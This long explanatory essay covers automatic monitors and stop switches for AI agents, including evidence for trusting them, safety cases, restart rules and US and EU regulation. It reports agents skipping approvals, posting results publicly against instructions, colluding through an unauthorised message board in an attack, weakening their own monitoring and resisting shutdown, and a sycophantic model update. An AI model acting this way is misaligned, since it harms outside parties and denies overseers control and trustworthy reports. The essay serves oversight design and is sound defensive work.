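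A good record supports only modest predictions, even for software that never changes. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that, if little is known about a system beforehand, one that has run for some period without failure has only about an even chance of running that long again without failure. A month of perfect operation therefore justifies some confidence that a monitor will work for the next month, but very little that it will work for the next ten years.

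### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers can sometimes prove that the switching logic is correct. For the refund agent, they might prove that once the trigger pauses a run, the payment service accepts no further orders from it, in whatever order delays and retries occur. A model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events in a simplified description of the software, can find errors that testers would rarely hit. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes an error in the DynamoDB database that took a sequence of 35 steps to appear. But a proof applies only to what the engineers described. Amazon's engineers had modelled how DynamoDB copies data between servers, while the 2025 outage began in the automation of its address records. Similarly, a proof about the refund trigger wouldn't show whether the monitor's flags are right. The Simplex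 architecture has the same limit, since its guarantee depends on an accurate model of what happens next.

Silent running tests the monitor's flags without acting on them. The monitor processes real runs and records what it would have done, and the specialist decides without seeing this record. Two weeks of this would produce about 825 flags. If 15.3 percent of them were correct, the true precision would probably be between 13 and 18 percent. Pausing the whole agent is worthwhile only if precision is above 14.5 percent, so the retailer still wouldn't know whether to allow it. With a precision so close to the threshold, the retailer would need about four and a half months of flags to be reasonably sure. Pausing a single run needs a precision of only 1 percent, and a day or two of silent running would be enough to test for that.

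Silent running can't show what happens once the software acts. A blocked agent may try another way to pay, customers may resend their requests, and a backlog may build up. Silent running also produces few examples of rare faults, so the retailer can use fault injection, in which engineers plant faults and see how the safeguards respond. They could use test accounts to request a third payment on an order, forge a warehouse record or send a message that tries to persuade the agent to pay. If the monitor catches 29 planted faults in a row, its miss rate for such faults is probably below 10 percent, and the retailer can learn this without anyone reading 29,000 runs. The engineers should also disable the monitor and delay its messages to check that the pause still works or fails as intended. Fault injection doesn't cover faults the engineers didn't think of, and if the same people built the monitor,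 they probably overlooked those faults then too.

Operators can include real faults in their tests by replaying past incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a long-running model's misaligned actions against new safeguards, which missed only minor ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one miss, in which the model had started a second coding session inside its own, in a mode that skips approvals, to reach a project-management tool.

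The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the safeguards using what it learned from these failures, so better results on the same cases were to be expected. OpenAI's existing evaluations had also missed these failures, which suggests that the next ones may again be unfamiliar. Finally, a replay can show that the monitor would have stopped the agent at, say, step 40, but not what the agent would have tried next.

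*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes a "stand-down drill" to test whether a stop order works. The organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The agent's reply that it has stopped doesn't count, because the software around the model may still be able to use its tools. For the refund agent, staff could stop a test run just after it orders a payment, then try the agent's login keys and look for queued payments and scheduled scripts.

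The piece argues that organisations should run the drill with agents working as a team. In the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. When agents can communicate, one may pass its task to another before it is stopped. Even without such cooperation, if each agent stops correctly 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all 1,200 will stop in only 30 percent of attempts. A drill with one agent would almost certainly succeed, so it would not reveal this problem. But staff usually know that a drill is coming and who will give the order, so a drill is weak evidence of how long they would take to notice a real problem.

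All of this evidence concerns only the activity that the monitor receives. If it catches 90 percent of the harmful runs it receives, but receives only 80 percent of all runs, it catches 72 percent of harmful runs overall, and fewer if harmful runs are more likely than others to be missing. An independent auditor can measure coverage by checking whether each payment in the bank's records matches a monitored run. The monitor's own log can't be used for this because the missing runs aren't in it. OpenAI says that before August 2026 its monitoring concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack on Hugging Face, however, came from an evaluation.

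### From advice to automatic action

An operator doesn't have to choose between full automation and none. It can introduce a corrective action in stages and let the evidence from each stage decide whether to go further. For pauses of the refund agent, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | Condition for entering | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Flags a run and leaves the response to the specialist | Silent running through a normal week and a busy one | The flags take up more time than they save |
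| Approved action | Prepares the pause and waits for her to confirm it | Precision clearly above the cost threshold, and a successful drill | She rejects many more pauses than expected |
| Automatic action | Pauses the run, then tells her | Approvals that she really checked, and a tested way to resume | A new version of the agent or monitor, a drop in coverage, or a wrongful pause that nobody can explain |

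Each action should have its own stage of automation, even when the same monitor triggers several. For example, a monitor could pause single runs automatically, request approval before pausing the whole agent, and only recommend a rollback, since a needless rollback costs $50,000.

Results from the approval stage can be misleading. Suppose the specialist examines half of the proposed pauses carefully and approves the other half out of habit. If 15 percent of those she examines are right, she will approve about 58 percent of the total. The retailer would conclude that the software was ready to act alone, even though she gave most of those approvals without checking. It could correct for this by having a second person examine a sample of approved pauses, or by including some proposals that it knows to be wrong.

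Going back a stage should need less evidence than going forward, because promotion can wait for another month of data, while a monitor that has started to fail does damage every day. The retailer could make some demotions automatic, for example whenever somebody installs a new version of the agent. But demotion gives the work back to people, and 59 flags a day at ten minutes each take almost ten hours. If the retailer has moved its second specialist to another job because the automatic pauses worked so well, it won't have enough staff to go back a stage even when the conditions for demotion are met.

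OpenAI has used a related staged approach for its models, though not for automatic corrections. After the failures in July, it paused access to the long-running model, added safeguards and restored limited access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards. It used smaller runs to validate them. Starting with smaller runs limits the harm if a safeguard fails, but a large run may produce a more capable model that gets past safeguards that held in the smaller ones.

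### Safety cases

Someone has to decide whether this evidence is enough. In aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, companies often present it as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A safety case for a monitor that pauses refunds would therefore not cover the same monitor if the retailer moved it to fraud checks.

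The argument starts from one claim and breaks it into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that automatic pauses of single runs are acceptably safe for refunds of up to $200, with the current versions of the agent and monitor. It would rest on claims such as these:

- A paused run makes no further payments. The evidence is a proof of the switching logic and a drill.
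- Fewer than 1 percent of honest customers have to wait because of a pause. Silent running supports this, provided that customers' requests haven't changed since.
- The specialist reviews each pause within half an hour. Her response times over the last three months are the evidence, including the busiest afternoon.
- The monitor receives every run that can make a payment. An auditor has compared its log with the bank's records.

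Writing the argument out exposes gaps that readers could overlook in a set of test results. In this example, no evidence yet supports a claim about misses. The retailer could add fault injection or argue that the $200 limit makes misses tolerable. Writing the argument out also shows which evidence expires, since a new version of the agent invalidates the main claim as written.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for the safety of an advanced AI system into four categories. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. An argument that relies on automatic correction is a control argument, so it has to hold even if the model behaves badly.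 Evidence that the model usually behaves well therefore can't replace evidence that the correction works.

How much protection Control Room's safety-case requirement gives depends on who approves the cases and how critically they read them.

Outsiders can assess the case for trusting an automatic correction system only if they have the figures behind it. Anthropic has published error rates for its coding agent's automatic blocks, but OpenAI has released no comparable record for Control Room, and the number of stops alone would not be enough. Missing figures also nearly ended Auto GCAS, the Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system. The Air Force had halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the decision in 2003, he found that the study "did not have denominators" because it counted accidents but not flying hours. Once he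 added the hours, he could show that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too late or were incapacitated. For an AI stop switch, the denominators are the number of jobs it monitored and the number of real faults among them.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, largely because they assumed that a type with some thirty years of service was safe and treated the work as documenting that belief.

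### Inattention after success

A long run of success can also make people worse at supervising an automatic system. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As automation took over more of a task, people did better in routine operation and had less work, but they were less aware of what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

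On that evidence, the risk for the refund desk begins before the software acts alone. At the approval stage, the software already selects the pause and the specialist only confirms it. This stage is meant to show whether the software should be given more autonomy, but it may also weaken the specialist's ability to judge that.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged how far the finding applies to real work. They tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't properly tested what happens when automation fails. Trained crews who share a control room may well stay more alert than volunteers in a laboratory. A specialist who handles a queue of refunds alone lacks their training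 and colleagues, so the laboratory result is probably the safer guide for her.

Vu and colleagues, who reviewed this research with a focus on office work, add that people can lose their knowledge of a process when they stop carrying it out. A specialist who has only confirmed pauses for a year may have forgotten how the warehouse records a partial return, which she needs to know to recognise a mistaken pause. If she used to recognise 80 percent of the mistaken pauses she reviewed and now recognises 40 percent, the share that the retailer repairs falls from 36 to 18 percent under the earlier assumptions. The monitor's error rates would not change.

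The retailer could have her handle some refunds entirely by hand each week, which would keep up her knowledge but slow service. It could also plant mistaken pauses among the real ones to see whether she notices. By the formula for error-free testing, she would have to catch 29 planted pauses in a row to show that she overlooks fewer than 10 percent. At five a week, that would take six weeks, and her habits may change in the meantime.

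## Oversight of learned, open-ended models

Planting mistaken pauses among the real ones works only if someone can tell which pauses are mistaken. Engineers who maintain aircraft or power plants can usually tell by measurement, because they know what each part should do and roughly how it can fail. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a language model, which learns from examples and then handles requests its developers did not foresee. Much of what engineers know about automatic correction still applies to language models, but several of the assumptions behind that knowledge hold only partly.

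### Faults that nobody has listed

Conventional safeguards usually start from a list of failures. UpGuard's *SI-17* summarises a US government security control under which organisations pair each failure they anticipate with a response that starts automatically. For example, when the link between two critical components goes down, the system follows a prewritten procedure.

The retailer could write such a list for the refund agent's connections and databases, but it would have more trouble listing everything a customer might talk the agent into. The Japan AI Safety Institute adds that an AI system's behaviour keeps changing as it interacts with real users, data and tools, so a list that was complete at release wouldn't stay complete. NIST held a workshop on the problem with more than 400 participants, and its report warns, according to MeriTalk, that incident procedures built for conventional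 software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

An operator can still limit the damage an agent does without listing its faults. Permissions, login keys and network connections are ordinary software, so the operator can set exact limits on them. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security experts argue that established methods can largely control language models. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* quotes specialists who would give each agent its own identity, permissions for one task, credentials that expire, and a gateway that inspects its requests. If the payment service caps refunds at $500,000 a day, the retailer knows its largest possible daily loss from refunds, however strangely the agent behaves.

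A tightly bounded agent does need less from its monitor, but the daily refund cap is loose because it has to leave room for the busiest day of the year. If legitimate refunds come to $300,000 on an ordinary day, the agent could wrongly pay out another $200,000 before reaching the cap. Permissions also don't limit what the agent tells customers about their rights.

A bound also protects only if someone sets it correctly. Anthropic's agents reached real organisations during tests in 2026 partly because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) tells operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

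### Normal behaviour without a specification

Whether a model has answered a worried user well is partly a matter of judgement, unlike whether a sensor reading is correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing a model update. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh good test results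 against the testers' vague concerns. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, complaints and internal signals had convinced staff that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday ordered a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Software might have started the rollback sooner, but it is hard to see what would have triggered it. A trigger based on user ratings would probably not have fired, since users had liked the model in the trial. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the fault.

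OpenAI has since promised to add the test it was missing. That test would catch the same fault next time, but not faults for which nobody has yet written a test, and OpenAI encountered several of those in 2026.

The case also does not prove that expert unease should always stop a release. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about all the bad ones and a quarter of the good ones. Then only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or 31 percent, of the releases they hold back are bad. Holding them back could still be sensible, because a week's delay does little harm. OpenAI decided afterwards to let such doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good.

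### Harm spread over a trajectory

Blocking single actions works when each harmful action is recognisable by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that this was not enough for a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models mostly gave up at an obstacle and went back to the user. The new model kept trying, and OpenAI found runs in which each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI therefore began to judge the trajectory, the whole sequence of reasoning steps and actions, by the result it was leading to.

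In one run, the model followed a benchmark's instructions to submit its results publicly, even though staff had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and built on it.

OpenAI's monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, and it can pause the session until the user has checked it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The model also tended to lose track of its instructions in long runs, so OpenAI trained it to remember them, which helped it follow them for longer.

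A monitor that judges whole trajectories has to read more than one that judges single actions. If it rereads everything after each step of a 1,000-step run, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or about 500,000 steps. Rereading every 50 steps reduces this to 10,500, but a harmful sequence may continue for another 50 steps before the monitor checks again. Keeping a running summary reduces the reading further, but works only if the summary preserves whatever later turns out to matter.

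Monitoring each trajectory separately can also miss harm that is spread across several runs. A customer might make twelve false claims of $150 in a month, each in a separate run and each plausible. Banks have looked for patterns across transactions for decades, and conventional methods handle sequences well when the harm can be counted. A limit of $600 per customer per month would stop this fraud after the fourth claim without analyzing the conversations, though a few honest customers would exceed it too. The trajectory monitor is more useful when no count can distinguish good runs from bad ones.

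OpenAI's replay of earlier misaligned runs gives some support for the monitor, but its severity ratings for the misses may be too lenient. One miss that OpenAI rated low in severity was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out and did nothing. If OpenAI based the rating on that outcome, the rating understates the monitor's failure, because the monitor still didn't catch the command.

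### Shared weaknesses and reactions to correction

The monitor of an AI agent often resembles the agent, because it is another language model and may even be a copy of the same one. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. His reason was that there is far too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

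A monitor that shares a weakness with the agent can still be useful, because its job is usually easier. For example, recognising a third payment on one order takes less skill than settling a disputed return. It still helps to make the monitor's errors less like the agent's. The National Law Review reports that the US agencies recommend cross-checking the facts of an incident with models from outside the agent's own family, and having people verify the most important facts. They also advise operators to treat everything a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

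Unlike a conventional machine, a model that can read about a safeguard might change its behaviour because the safeguard exists. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in up to 97 percent of runs under some test conditions. Outside such tests, Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring during routine coding work in October 2026.

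Researchers disagree about what the shutdown tests measure. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that the resistance disappeared in the models they examined once the instructions clearly said that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were resolving a conflict between two instructions, not protecting themselves. Schlatter and colleagues still saw some interference with shutdown even when the instructions forbade it.

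The location of a stop switch matters more to its designer than the agent's motive. A switch the agent cannot reach, such as OpenAI's Control Room, works the same way regardless of how the agent views it, although an agent that conceals a fault can delay the decision to use the switch.

### Many copies of one model

AI agents can cause harm together, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face, but when agents are identical copies, a fault found in one copy's weights is in all of them, and a single repair can be applied to every copy. It is harder to decide what else to stop while nobody knows whether the fault lies in the weights, the instructions or one customer's message. The US agencies recommend shutting down the affected trajectories and pausing similar agents. All of the refund agent's runs use the same model and instructions, so on a broad reading of "similar", this would mean pausing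 the whole agent.

That would turn a $5 pause into one that costs about $1,000 every half hour. Pausing only the runs that share a suspected cause is cheaper. But the broader pause is justified for agents that can attack other companies' computers, because the fault may already have harmed someone by the time it appears in another run.

### What people do when nobody approves each action

Someone has to decide in advance what software may do on its own. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, along with software to enforce it automatically. Most of the expert judgement goes into this policy. The engineer can set a threshold on the monitor's score, but the person responsible for the refund desk should decide whether a needless half-hour pause is worth $1,000. The policy also needs a date for its next review, because the costs and the agent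 will change.

Experts can also review a sample of runs after they finish. Suppose the monitor leaves 10,000 runs a day unflagged, and one of them is harmful. An expert who reads 100 of them at random each day will find a harmful one about every 100 days. If she knows that half of the missed runs fall among the riskiest 5 percent of requests, such as those for expensive items with no photograph, she can read 100 of those a day instead and find one about every ten days. She should still read some random runs, because the risky sample can't show how many harmful runs the monitor misses among the other requests.

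Appeals bring in cases that a sample would miss. A customer whose refund has stalled has a reason to complain, and may have a receipt that the monitor didn't have. But appeals reveal almost none of the refunds that the monitor should have paused but didn't, and they also undercount wrongful pauses. If one in five wrongly delayed customers complains, ten complaints mean fifty customers were wrongly delayed. The person hearing appeals needs the power to release a refund, and the retailer has to tell customers when a refund is paused, or they won't know there is anything to appeal.

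### Approval by habit

Operators could avoid much of this by asking a person before every action, but people who receive frequent requests tend to approve them. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone proves little. Anthropic's coding study provides better evidence, since testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands and caught fewer as a session went on.

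Medicine has a longer record of the same problem. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so an override could be the right choice. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during a patient's visit. If that decline compounds, they are about a quarter as likely to accept a reminder in a visit with five as in a visit with one.

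Users can approve an agent's actions less carefully without supervising it less. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent. They seem to have stopped approving each step and begun watching for trouble. That is possible for a user with one agent on a screen, but the refunds specialist can't watch 10,000 runs a day.

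It therefore makes sense to keep human approval for a few decisions with large consequences. Restarting a system after a serious fault is usually one of them.

### Who may restart a stopped system

Many operators would accept a simple rule that software may stop the system but only people may restart it. Stopping can be worthwhile even on weak evidence because waiting often does little harm. Restarting requires evidence that the cause is gone, but a stopped agent produces no new behaviour for the monitor to evaluate.

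People can also find out information that the restored software lacks. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* describes a Microsoft 365 outage of about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. The city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online counters closed through the weekend even as Microsoft restored service, then reopened them one by one after checks. Only the council could tell which payments and applications had gone through, because Microsoft could only tell whether its own services worked. No AI agent caused the outage, but the article warns that after the next one, an agent that blindly repeats an unfinished purchase could buy everything twice.

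The rule can be expensive when nobody is available. Suppose a flag pauses the whole refund agent at 2 a.m. and the specialist arrives at 8. After half an hour, software could instead give the agent a set of test orders and restart it if it passes. If the flag was false, the earlier restart avoids 5.5 hours of downtime at about $2,000 an hour, or $11,000. If the fault is real and the test misses it, the agent makes 330 more wrong payments, worth $66,000, for a net loss of $55,000 after subtracting the $11,000 of restored service.

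Let p be the chance that the flag is right and m the chance that the test misses a real fault. If a healthy agent always passes, restarting automatically is cheaper when

(1 − p) × $11,000 > p × m × $55,000

or, solved for m, when m is below (1 − p) / (5 × p).

With a precision of 91 percent, restarting is cheaper only if the test misses no more than about 2 percent of real faults, so the retailer should probably wait for the specialist. With a precision of 15 percent, that limit rises above 100 percent, so restarting is cheaper even if the test misses every fault. In that case, requiring a human restart mostly keeps the refund desk closed because of false alarms. For an agent that could break into other companies' systems, the $55,000 figure would be far larger, and hardly any test would be good enough.

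The rule fails altogether where stopping the system is itself dangerous. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it. If a monitor stops a hospital's supply-ordering agent on a Friday evening and the only manager allowed to restart it is away, the wards could run short by Sunday.

A better rule for such systems is that software may reduce an agent's authority but only people may increase it, provided that essential work continues at the reduced level. The hospital agent could repeat standing orders and draft new ones, but not send the drafts. Eurasia Review proposes something similar for restarts, where agents may prepare work but a person must verify high-impact actions first. The rule needs exceptions. It is sometimes safer for the database migration agent to finish its current batch, so its designers have to list that as a permitted way of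 stopping.

The operator also has to name who may stop and restart an agent. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT may stop an agent that comes inside purchased software, and the same question applies to restarting it. The vendor knows whether it has repaired the model, while the customer knows which orders are half finished. Requiring both to agree is safest for payments, but it makes it more likely that someone whose approval is needed will be unavailable.

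### The US practices of October 2026

The voluntary practices published by NIST, the NSA and CISA are the most detailed official description so far of how to stop and restart highly capable agents. They refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's term. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or controls. It would be an incident if the refund agent invented a reason to pay itself, but not if a customer's message manipulated it into paying twice, because the agencies treat actions that an attacker caused as instructed.

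The agencies recommend shutting down the affected trajectories automatically, without requiring a person to confirm first. The Vanguard USA reports that operators should also have shutdown policies for control failures and for monitors that stop working or are tampered with. Like Control Room, such a policy fails closed and has the drawback that an outage also stops healthy work.

After stopping an agent, the operator should revoke the credentials it has used, rebuild the compromised environment and look for hidden ways back in. The agencies want operators to preserve whatever model weights, intermediate checkpoints and logs an investigation needs, including records of actions that the controls rejected. Those records may be the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do, but they are easy to discard as harmless. The National Law Review points out that keeping this material can conflict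 with privacy duties and deletion schedules, and advises companies to resolve the conflict before an incident.

Before a restart, the operator should rebuild from versions it has verified and confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and the shutdown mechanism work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the trajectory. OpenAI warns that a model may not take the same actions the second time, so a single replay is weak evidence. For incidents during training, the practices also include "training-safe recovery".

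Senior leaders should make the final decision, resuming training or testing only if they are satisfied with the risk, and the operator should document the risk they accept. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives more personally involved in both pausing and restarting projects, once staff have told them about the risks. Executives can bear the cost of a delay, but they may also want the product released, which is one reason the agencies recommend outside auditors. Critics complain that AI companies rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR, for audits.

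### The people outside the laboratory

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues that this focus neglects the agents' victims. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing such an agent at the time.

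Delay can leave victims with little evidence. By his account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, while many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. A victim with that policy would have six days to save its earliest records of the breach. Under the practices, an AI company would also revoke only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel its own.

The criticism is fair about the intended readers, but the practices do address victims. Under them, AI companies would notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including parties that were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts. Mitiga works in the market his advice would enlarge. His advice to keep independent logs for longer still seems sound, because nobody can notify a victim before discovering the incident.

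Organisations that use agents but do not develop them have other guidance, including the August 2026 advice from Britain's NCSC on halting agents immediately. Under that advice, the retailer using the refund agent needs a way to stop payments without waiting for the model's developer. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes earlier guidance from the United States, Britain and three allies, which recommends introducing agents in stages and calls for human oversight and explicit accountability.

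### What the law requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but Articles 14, 15 and 20 cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The refund agent would probably fall outside them. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

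Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to reject or reverse an output and stop the system "in a safe state". They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. These requirements don't forbid an automatic stop. The article requires a human decision only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses can be exempt from this rule.

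Article 15 requires systems to withstand errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Software could disable the system, but the provider remains responsible for that action.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train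 and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

| Text | Status | Does it require a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for biometric matches; otherwise people must be able to stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 20 | Same dates | No; they require resilience and prompt correction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, in committee | Not for a company's own stop; the government could also order one |
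| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | Not for a stop; senior leaders should approve the restart |
| NCSC advice | Advisory | No; organisations should be able to halt agents at once |

According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's main argument is that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems, even as those systems begin to make payments or control transport. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

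In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use this power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is persuasive, especially since companies would have 15 days to report an incident. It applies less when a company knows about a fault and refuses to act, since an order could still help after several days. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible. The bill would require something narrower, since a developer can cut off models on its own servers, though not copies that others have downloaded.

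Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill as written might not cover a similar breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the developer doesn't offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.
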